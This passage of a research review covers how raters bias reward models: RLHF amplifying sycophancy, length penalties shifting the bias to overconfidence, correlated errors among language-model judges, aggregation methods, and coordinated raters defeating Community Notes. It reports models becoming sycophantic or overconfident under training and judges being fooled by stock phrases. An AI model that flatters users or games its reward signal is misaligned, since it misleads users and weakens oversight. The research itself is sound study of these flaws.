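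A reward model can learn to favour agreement even if raters do so only slightly. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens for a prompt containing a false belief. They considered every pair of answers in which one agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' preferences, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score exactly when the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over these pairs, are positive.

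The kind of answer that wins more often can therefore still get a lower average score from the reward model. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is excellent. The log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer are 0.41 for each of the nine pairs and −4.6 for the tenth, so the average is about −0.09. The reward model will score corrections slightly higher on average, although agreeing answers win most of the comparisons.

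Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is with factual questions from an existing test of sycophancy, in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

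They also suspect that raters who write their own prompts favour agreement more, because they share the mistaken beliefs in those prompts. The large gap in Chatbot Arena, where people ask their own questions, fits this idea. But the three collections also differ in topics, instructions and the models that wrote the answers, so comparing them is not a proper test of it.

When a language model is the rater, the rubric it is given can create the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a language model favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small model on ratings from rubrics that either emphasized or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the rubrics emphasized the values than when they suppressed them. With randomly chosen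 values, emphasis sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it. The rater may have followed the rubrics that favoured sycophancy faithfully, in which case the mistake lies in the rubrics.

### What happens when developers correct for a feature

Subtracting the bias from the reward can correct it, but the comparisons alone are not enough to determine how much to subtract. In the cat example, subtracting 0.8 points per unit of length lowers the long answer's score from 2.6 to its true value of 1. If extra detail deserved 0.3 points per unit, the same subtraction would penalize useful answers for their length.

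Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty while training a three-billion-parameter version of Llama with reinforcement learning. They subtracted up to 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
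| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When one feature no longer raises the reward, training pushes the model towards another that the reward model also favours. Hedges take up words, so a penalty on length can discourage them. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have called the correction a success.

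Answer length is also linked to agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophantic answers, although the researchers found no significant increase in sycophancy in their training experiment.

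Another method estimates how a reward model's scores rise with length and subtracts the resulting curve. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, the average strength of the correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037. That figure pools answers to different prompts, whereas training compares answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and for three of them this new bias was stronger than the original one. On a set of mathematics problems, all five reward models still tended to score longer answers higher.

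Lamparth and colleagues proved that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a correction to a biased reward model worked, moved the bias to another feature or removed something useful, even if the true quality of every answer is known. In their proof, four starting models have identical test results but different outcomes after training, because each produces different answers for the reward model to choose among. They recommend training at least two different starting models with the corrected reward, then measuring accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy in the results. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without introducing another.

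Shapira and colleagues designed a correction for agreement that changes training as little as possible. It subtracts a penalty from answers that endorse a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making such answers more common. With $\beta$ as the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the amount to subtract is

$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right)$$

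where $m_{\text{agree}}$ and $m_{\text{correct}}$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers. If every agreeing answer scores 2.6 and every correction scores 2, the penalty is 0.6.

This correction does not reduce any sycophancy already in the starting model. It also requires a program that can detect both agreement and false beliefs, and training may teach the model to endorse the user in ways the program does not detect. Shapira and colleagues have not tested whether their minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

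## Correlated errors between raters

Two raters who both strongly prefer long answers will usually both pick the wrong answer about Schrödinger's cat when it is the longer one. Their errors are correlated, meaning they tend to fall on the same items, so conditional independence fails.

Record each error as 1 and each correct label as 0. The error correlation $r$ is the ordinary correlation between two raters' records. If both raters have the error rate $\varepsilon$, then

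$$P(\text{both wrong}) = \varepsilon^2 + r\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$$

Two raters who are each wrong on 20% of items will both be wrong on 4% of them if their errors are independent, and on 8.8% if the correlation $r$ between their errors is 0.3.

Raters' errors can be correlated because the raters share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers. They may also lack the same knowledge. If no rater knows the physics needed to judge two answers, the longer one may sound better informed to all of them. Guidelines that tell every rater to reward detail can have the same effect. Raters may also copy from one another or from the same chatbot, or coordinate to push a result. Language models used as raters can make correlated errors because they learn from overlapping collections of text and developers often give them similar architectures and prompts.

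### The effective number of raters

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied a formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling to panels of language models. It gives the number of independent raters whose average vote would be as steady as that of $n$ correlated ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

The variance of an average of $n$ independent votes is the variance of one vote divided by $n$. If every pair of votes has a positive correlation $r$, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of $1+(n-1)r$, because each vote is correlated with the $n-1$ others. The $n$ votes are then worth $n/(1+(n-1)r)$ independent votes, an effective number that approaches $1/r$ as $n$ grows.

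| Number of raters | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.3$ | $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

The effective number of raters measures how much the average vote varies, not how often the majority is right. Suppose raters are right 99% of the time on half the items and 61% of the time on the other half. Their error correlation is 0.23, so even a very large panel is equivalent to at most 4.4 independent raters. Yet the majority of a large enough panel would be right on every item, because 61% is above one half. Now suppose instead that all raters are wrong on the same 5.3% of items and that each is wrong 15.5% of the time on the rest. Average accuracy is still 80% and the correlation is still 0.23, but the majority can't be right on more than 94.7% of the items.

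### How dependence misleads the Dawid-Skene model

The three-rater identity behind the Dawid-Skene model assumes independent errors. For raters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the average product of the two weak raters' labels should be 0.04. Suppose that the weak raters copy each other so often that it is 0.5, which means that they agree on 75% of items instead of 52%. Each is still right 60% of the time and still has an average product of 0.16 with the strong rater. The identity now gives

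$$(2p_{\text{strong}}-1)^2 = \frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.5} = 0.051 \qquad (2p_{\text{weak}}-1)^2 = \frac{0.16 \times 0.5}{0.16} = 0.5$$

The strong rater's estimated accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.61, while the weak raters' rises from 0.6 to 0.85. When the weak raters agree with each other against the strong one, the model assigns their label a 96% chance of being right, although the real chance is 16%. The combined labels are right 70% of the time, compared with 90% for the strong rater alone.

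These three raters' labels cannot reveal the mistake, because the wrong accuracies reproduce the frequency of every combination of votes exactly. Adding a fourth rater who is independent of the others and right 80% of the time shows that some raters have correlated errors, but not which ones. The labels fit the true explanation, in which the weak raters copy each other. They fit equally well if the weak raters are independent and right 85% of the time, while the strong rater and the new one are right 61% and 58% of the time and have correlated errors.

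Researchers also use the Dawid-Skene model with too few raters to estimate the raters' accuracy. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran, 2026) used it to merge the labels that two language models gave to 35,361 comments in software code. One question had six possible labels, so the two raters provided only 35 independent frequencies for estimating 65 unknowns. The ratings therefore could not determine the language models' accuracy, even if their errors were independent. The 500 comments that people had labelled by hand could provide the missing information if used as gold items.

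### What it takes to correct for dependence

If developers know which raters depend on each other, they can group those raters and apply the identity to one rater from each of three groups. In the example with four raters, leaving out one of the weak ones gives 0.16 × 0.48 / 0.12 = 0.64 for the strong rater, which corresponds to the correct accuracy of 0.9. Group models use all the raters by giving each group a hidden vote, which its members follow with some error. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) consider group models a poor description of language models, whose training data, architectures and prompts overlap in ways that do not form separate groups.

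They use a model of pairwise dependence instead, which physicists developed for magnets and call the Ising model. Let $v_j$ be 1 if rater $j$ votes for label 1, and 0 otherwise. For an item with true label $y$,

$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n \mid y) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)} v_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}^{(y)}\, v_j v_k\Big)$$

The number $h_j$ sets how readily rater $j$ votes for label 1, and a positive $W_{jk}$ makes raters $j$ and $k$ more likely to both vote for it. If every $W_{jk}$ is zero, this is the Dawid-Skene model for two labels.

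If the dependence between raters is the same for both true labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with corrected weights. In the three-rater example, the strong rater's vote should have a weight of 2.2 and each weak rater's vote a weight of 0.27, instead of the 0.46 and 1.76 that the Dawid-Skene model wrongly assigns. When answers are randomly placed on the left or right, their content gives no reason to expect stronger dependence when the better answer is on the left, so a weighted vote with corrected weights should usually be enough.

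The dependence between raters can also differ with the true label, and the pattern of agreement is then itself evidence about the label. Balasubramanian and colleagues proved that a rule that assumes independence can then keep making errors however many raters vote, even if each rater is better than chance. In their construction, raters vote fairly independently when the true label is 0. When it is 1, they nearly all vote the same way, usually but not always for 1. A near-unanimous vote for 0 is therefore evidence that the true label is 1, but a rule that only adds up votes chooses 0.

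In a numerical example with three raters, one combination of votes gives label 1 a probability of 96.8% if the raters are assumed to be independent, but the correct probability is 3.8%. The example is extreme, since two of the raters are worse than chance and the combination occurs on only one item in 400. Over all combinations, assuming independence lowers accuracy from 86% to 84%.

Pairwise models need more raters than the Dawid-Skene model. With three raters and two labels, the ratings give seven independent frequencies, but the pairwise model has 10 unknowns if the dependence between raters is the same for both labels and 13 if it differs. With six raters, there are 63 frequencies and at most 43 unknowns, though the frequencies still may not determine every unknown.

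Gold items avoid these problems because they show directly how often each rater is wrong and which raters are wrong together. Kohli found that estimates of the effective number settled after about 200 items with known labels. However, the gold items must resemble the ordinary ones, because raters who share a mistake only on difficult physics will look independent on gold items that test simple facts.

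### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
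| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Same wrong answer if models picked wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |

The random baseline is too low, because people and models both choose some wrong options more often than others. But the differences between pairs of models show that shared origins matter too. On Hugging Face, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, and a shared architecture with 7.6 points more. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

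More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for the developer and, where they knew it, the architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models. Their measure, called CAPA, compares the observed agreement between two models with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

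$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}}$$

Two independent models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly should agree on about 65% of them. If two models with that accuracy agree on 80%, $\kappa$ is 0.42. CAPA also uses the probabilities the models give each option, when available. Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five accuracy bands and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. The average $\kappa$ rose with accuracy.

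Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain some of it. When a key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly count as making the same error. These false errors make up a larger share of the recorded errors of models that make few real ones.

Shared mistakes distort ratings because a language model accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models rate the free-text answers of 39 others as correct or incorrect, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. All nine raters gave higher ratings to models that resembled them more, even after the researchers controlled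 for accuracy.

Overlap in errors also affects training on another model's labels. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, and the larger models improved more on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but only −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

Kohli measured the effect in a panel of nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models labelled 1,000 items from each of four datasets. For MNLI and SNLI, they labelled whether one sentence follows from another. For AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses better explains some events, and for RewardBench, they chose the better of two answers.

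| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of raters | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted majority vote with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

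On MNLI, all nine models gave the same label to 319 items, and 9.1% of these labels were wrong. Independent raters of the same accuracy would be unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such items. Asking the models to reason in writing before answering raised the error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

For three of the datasets, the true label was the majority view of 100 people. Some of those items are ambiguous, so models that agree with each other against a narrow human majority may not be wrong. RewardBench, the fourth dataset, has more definite labels and had the highest error correlation. It is also the closest to the comparisons developers use in training.

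Kohli attributes only 7% of the shortfall on MNLI to shared difficulty, but measures difficulty by human disagreement. Cong and colleagues found that people and language models have trouble with largely different summaries, so this measure probably misses many items that are hard mainly for models.

Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce correlated errors in Kohli's panel. The error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies, though only two pairs came from the same company. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Its panel of 21 model and prompt combinations was equivalent to 2.6 independent raters. That panel was still more accurate than any single member, while Kohli's panel did not beat its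 best member on three of the four datasets.

### How well dependence-aware aggregation works

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested their pairwise models using six language models' votes on whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is free of factual errors.

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
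| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Pairwise model, same dependence for both labels | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Pairwise model, dependence differs by label | 90% | 79% | 68% |

None of these tasks compares two answers, so the additional gain from label-specific dependence may not carry over to preference data with random placement.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, looked for the hidden cause of the dependence. Their method assumes that every rater's score reflects both the quality of the answer and one or more confounders, other influences that raters share, such as the answer's length. CARE-Tensor, the version for two-way choices, first uses the correlations between scores to split the raters into three sets that are independent of one another given quality and the confounder. It then uses products of scores from all three sets, in a more general form of the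 three-rater identity, to recover the typical scores for each combination of quality (high or low) and confounder (present or absent).

The calculation cannot identify which hidden influence is quality, so Zhao and colleagues assume that quality causes the strongest variation shared across raters. If nearly all the raters respond more to length than to quality, length will be misidentified as quality. In that case the method needs a small set of items rated by people.

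The tests of the method used 11 to 20 language models of up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the share of labels that matched human labels. CARE-SVD is the version of the method for continuous scores.

| | Chatbot Arena | PKU, better answer | PKU, safer answer | SHP | Summaries | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 51.7% | 70.1% | 69.8% | 62.6% | 60.0% | 69.1% |
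| Dawid-Skene | 54.6% | 55.1% | 54.8% | 61.2% | 70.5% | 73.5% |
| GLAD | 51.0% | 69.7% | 67.1% | 64.4% | 71.8% | 69.5% |
| MACE | 55.0% | 73.4% | 73.5% | 58.0% | 70.6% | 73.2% |
| CARE-SVD | 58.0% | 69.1% | 69.0% | 54.3% | 69.5% | 77.8% |
| CARE-Tensor | 56.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% | 69.5% | 81.4% | 74.9% |

CARE-Tensor beat majority vote and the Dawid-Skene model on all six datasets. On the two PKU datasets, the Dawid-Skene model was about 15 points worse than majority vote, as one would expect if a group of models with shared errors had dominated its estimates. CARE-SVD was worse than majority vote on three datasets, so a developer without known labels could choose the wrong version of CARE.

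Another test used wrong answers that contained little more than a stock phrase. When the phrase was "Thought process:", majority vote accepted 67% of them as correct and CARE-Tensor accepted none. With "Solution", the rates were 56% and 37%.

Kohli argues that no method of combining votes can make up for correlated errors. Weights based on each model's accuracy on gold items closed at most 11% of the gap to independent raters. But these weights, like majority vote and the Dawid-Skene model, don't account for which raters make mistakes together. Weights based on the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than majority vote on AlphaNLI. Kohli did not test the pairwise model or CARE. In the three-rater example, accounting for dependence raises accuracy from 70% to 90% because one rater is both good and independent, but if every rater misses the same wrong word, there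 is no correct vote to give more weight to.

### Panels of people and language models

Adding a rater with different errors can help more than adding another similar one. Suppose nine language models have equal error rates and an error correlation of 0.4, which makes them equivalent to 2.1 independent raters. A tenth model raises this to 2.2. If the tenth rater is instead a person with the same error rate, whose errors correlate at only 0.1 with each model's, the figure rises to 2.5 with equal votes and 2.8 with the best weights.

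The correlation of 0.1 is only an assumption, and Kohli leaves the value of mixed panels open. For people alone, Kohli estimated that ten raters are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, corresponding to error correlations of 0.08 to 0.16. The comparison with models favours people, because a majority of the same human raters defined the true labels. If most of them made the same mistake, it became the true label, and models that avoided it were marked wrong.

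*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) compared people and small language models on 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. Two of 33 students judged each pair, and a model's preference was the answer to which it assigned the higher probability. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was about 0.4 between people and at least 0.75 between the paired models. The pairs on which people disagreed with each other overlapped by less than 7% with those on which the models did.

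This suggests that people could add information that more models would not. However, the data had no true labels, so different patterns of disagreement need not mean different errors. The probability a model assigns to an answer is also not a judgement of its quality. When the researchers asked the models for ratings directly, the correlation with human labels was at most about 0.25.

### Coordinated raters in Community Notes

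Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, already corrects for one kind of correlated error. Users write notes on misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system models the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, $i_u$ is the rater's leniency and $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness. The product $f_u f_n$ is large when the rater and the note lean the same way, for example politically. Approval from one side therefore counts mainly as evidence of a shared leaning, and approval from both sides as evidence of helpfulness. The system publishes a note only if $i_n$ is above 0.4 and $f_n$ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

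In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings, so they knew how helpful each note really was. With 2,000 honest raters who each rated all 2,000 notes, the system published all but 1.3% of the helpful ones. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it failed to publish roughly 40% of them.

They then added bad raters, who reversed their ratings of helpful notes. When about 12% of raters always did this, the system published no helpful notes at all. The system has a filter that removes users whose ratings match the final decisions on notes less than two thirds of the time. The filter removed most bad raters when there were few of them. Above about 12%, the bad raters changed the final decisions, so their ratings matched and the filter kept them.

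In another simulation, the bad raters reversed only their ratings of helpful notes that leaned one way. When they made up about 20% of all raters, they blocked every helpful note with that leaning, while other notes were almost unaffected. The share of bad raters needed to block 90% of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%, depending on how polarized the raters were and whether they mostly rated notes from their own side.

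These simulated raters followed the system's own formula, with a single dimension of bias. Real raters differ in more ways, so the formula would describe them less well, but they would also find it harder to coordinate perfectly. The attack cut the share of targeted notes that the system published from about 20% to 1%. To notice this drop, X would need an independent way to tell which way a note leans, because the attack also makes the system's own estimates of $f_n$ less accurate.

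## Disagreement that is not error

The Dawid-Skene model and similar models assume that every item has one true label. Under that assumption, whenever two raters give different labels, at least one has made an error. The assumption is reasonable when raters look for tooth decay on an X-ray, but not when they compare responses and want different things from them.

Suppose ten raters compare answers that are equally accurate but differ in length. Seven prefer brevity, three prefer detail, and each rater follows their own taste 90% of the time. The Dawid-Skene model takes the majority's taste as the truth, so it estimates an accuracy of 0.9 for the seven and 0.1 for the three. It then treats a vote by one of the three for the detailed answer as evidence that the short one is better. If every rater votes by taste, the split of seven to three therefore counts as ten to none, and the model gives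 odds of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion to one, that the short answer is better.

Developers who only want to know what most raters would choose get the right result. But if one of the three is the only person to judge a pair and picks the detailed answer, the model infers that the short one is better. The original labels favour short answers 66% of the time, while the corrected ones look almost unanimous.

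The model can also discount good judgements about facts. Suppose half the items are factual, and all ten raters are right on 90% of those. The three raters now match the majority on 90% of the factual items and 10% of the rest, so their estimated accuracy is about 0.5. The model therefore gives their votes no weight, even on the factual items, where they are as accurate as the other seven.

### Four causes of a split vote

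Suppose a user asks whether to leave a secure job to start a business. One answer encourages the user and the other lists the risks. Raters must pick the more helpful answer, and they split six to four.

Raters may disagree because they have different values, for example about how much risk people should take. They may read the criterion differently, with some taking "helpful" to mean informative and others emotionally supportive. They may find both answers acceptable but have to choose one. Or they may have no opinion and pick an answer just to finish the task.

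These four causes of disagreement can produce identical votes, but each calls for a different response. If raters have different values, developers can preserve both preferences or train models for different users. If raters interpret the instructions differently, developers should rewrite the instructions. Raters who accept both answers need a way to say so. If raters have no opinion, their choices contain nothing worth learning.

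### Ratings without a settled preference

Surveys have the same problem. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers, which suggested that many had no settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues apply this idea to RLHF and divide ratings into four categories.

| Category | What happens | What the rating reveals about the rater's values | Suggested response |
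|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers anyway | Nothing | Drop it or reduce its weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A little | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The task is faulty, or the rater misunderstands it | Nothing | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though it may not be settled | The most | Train on it and preserve differences between raters |

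This taxonomy classifies single ratings, so it does not exactly match the four causes of a split vote. It has no separate category for a rater who finds both answers acceptable. Different readings of a criterion are a fault in the task, but consistency tests do not detect them.

To look for unstable ratings, the researchers used PRISM, a dataset in which people score language models' answers. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical cases scored by the same person, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%). Only 65 of those 136 pairs had the same prompt and the same answer, and only 44 of those 65 also had answers from the same model. They classified these 44 by hand.

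| Category | Cases | Example | One rater's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | An answer that only repeats the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

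The sample is small and includes only cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points, so it cannot show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The categories also depend on the researchers' view of whether anyone could hold a stable preference about the content. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues see this pattern as support for their taxonomy, but they chose the categories partly by type of content.

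A second test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers judged that the prompts in each of three pairs made the same request in different words.

| Request | Average score for each wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to reverse-engineer an app for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
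| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, 16.7% of the differences were larger than 30 points. One rater scored the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. In four other pairs, the researchers considered one prompt clearly more harmful, but 7.9% of the responses scored it more than 15 points lower than the milder one.

The test cannot show how much of this instability comes from the wording. Nobody in PluriHarms scored the same prompt twice, so some scores might have changed just as much without any rewording. A single researcher also decided which prompts were equivalent. The 15-point gap between the average scores for the reactor prompts suggests that raters as a group saw a real difference. One prompt mentions ignoring alarms, while the other is about how to maximize power output, which may sound more like an engineer's question.

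### Inconsistent raters and lenient harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistent raters are more lenient about harm. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated this ratio for each rater and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in a random set of the rater's scores}}$$

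A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they would across randomly selected prompts. Raters whose inconsistency was below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the others. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency goes along with more permissive judgements, so it is not symmetric noise.

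But this ratio can be high for a rater who never contradicts themselves. Suppose a strict rater gives 100 to every prompt about self-harm and 0 to harmless prompts. This rater's scores within the theme do not vary, so the ratio is zero. A more lenient rater gives 100 to the worst half of the self-harm prompts and 0 to the milder half. The lenient rater's ratio is much higher, although both raters follow a clear rule. The link with leniency could therefore partly reflect how finely raters distinguish between prompts on the same theme.

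The researchers then simulated majority votes by panels of five. Filtering out the more inconsistent raters reversed the harmfulness verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix, 17 verdicts reversed when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. Any change of panel would probably reverse some verdicts, because five votes on a close question can go either way. A comparison with a random half of the raters would show how many such reversals to expect.

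A reversed verdict is not necessarily better. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) warns that agreement rates calculated after filtering describe only the ratings that remain and are not corrected values for the whole set. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that filtering or weighting improves a reward model. Inconsistency also varied more between themes than between raters, with variances of 0.036 and 0.008, so removing whole raters would discard many of their steadier judgements.

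### Forced choices between acceptable answers

A rater may have a clear view that more than one label is reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. For example, a sarcastic comment may be toxic under one reading of the instructions and harmless under another.

Their model starts with the set of labels that each rater considers reasonable. For a question about toxicity, this set can be "toxic", "not toxic" or both. Let $\theta$ list the share of raters with each set, and let the matrix $F$ give the probability that a rater with a given set picks each label when only one is allowed. The recorded shares $O$ are then

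$$O = F\,\theta$$

Two groups of raters can make the same forced choices while holding different views, for example when raters who accept both labels pick each one half the time.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 40% | 55% |
| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 30% | 45% |
| Both are reasonable | 30% | 0% |
| Choose "toxic" when forced | 55% | 55% |
| Consider "toxic" reasonable | 70% | 55% |

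A website that removes comments at least 60% of people could reasonably call toxic should remove the comment in the first case but not the second. Guerdan and colleagues proved that forced choices cannot distinguish such cases unless the options and instructions cover every possible set of reasonable labels, for example by adding "maybe" for comments where both labels are reasonable.

Rater error enters through a second matrix, $E$, which gives the probability that a rater with one set of acceptable labels responds as if they had another, for example after misreading the comment:

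$$O = F\,E\,\theta$$

More careful raters would bring $E$ closer to a matrix with no errors but would not remove the effect of $F$, because even a perfectly careful rater who accepts both labels has to pick one.

The distinction matters when developers choose a language model to replace human raters. Guerdan and colleagues compared candidate models on 11 rating tasks. In an early version of the toxicity test with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most with people's forced choices and Mistral Small came seventh. When the comparison used every label that people would accept, Mistral Small came first. In the published version, which tested nine models, they found that choosing a model by its agreement with forced choices could give results up to 31% worse.

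However, the human datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate which other labels people would have accepted. They varied the probability that a rater who picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. The best ordinary measure did almost as well as the researchers' own until this probability reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Finding out whether real raters exceed that level would require new data. The researchers found that asking raters about 100 items both ways, once with a forced choice and once for all reasonable labels, worked nearly as well as knowing $F$ exactly.

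When raters compare answers, the simplest remedy is a tie option with clear instructions about when to use it. RGPO infers additional ties from divided votes, but votes can also divide because raters have strong, opposing preferences.

### Models that allow more than one consensus

Defenders of noise models can reply that the problem is a model with too few parameters. In the example with ten raters, a Bradley-Terry model with a separate length term for each rater fits the data well without giving any rater a competence below one half. For answers whose lengths differ by one unit, the term is 2.2 in favour of brevity for seven raters and 2.2 in favour of detail for the other three.

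Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such extensions could fit much of the pattern they found, but argue that standard noise models are poorly suited to inconsistency that leans towards leniency. A severity term for each rater, as in the many-facet Rasch model, could represent much of that lean. It is harder to answer their other argument, that a fitted parameter does not show whether developers should keep a rating, discard it or rewrite the question. The length terms in the example would be the same whether the three raters valued detail or mistook it for accuracy. Models of content bias have the same ambiguity.

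*Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) presents a model for anthropologists who interview people about their culture without knowing the right answers or how much each person knows. The model, called cultural consensus theory, estimates both from how much the people agree with each other, much as the Dawid-Skene model does. A person's competence in this model is how close their answers are to the group's shared answers.

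The theory also includes a test of whether there is one consensus. The test uses a square table of the agreement between every pair of raters, corrected for chance. If all raters share the same underlying answers, a single pattern explains most of the table, and the largest eigenvalue, which measures how much that pattern explains, is far above the second largest. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) describes the usual rule, which takes a ratio above 3 between the largest and second-largest eigenvalues as evidence of one consensus.

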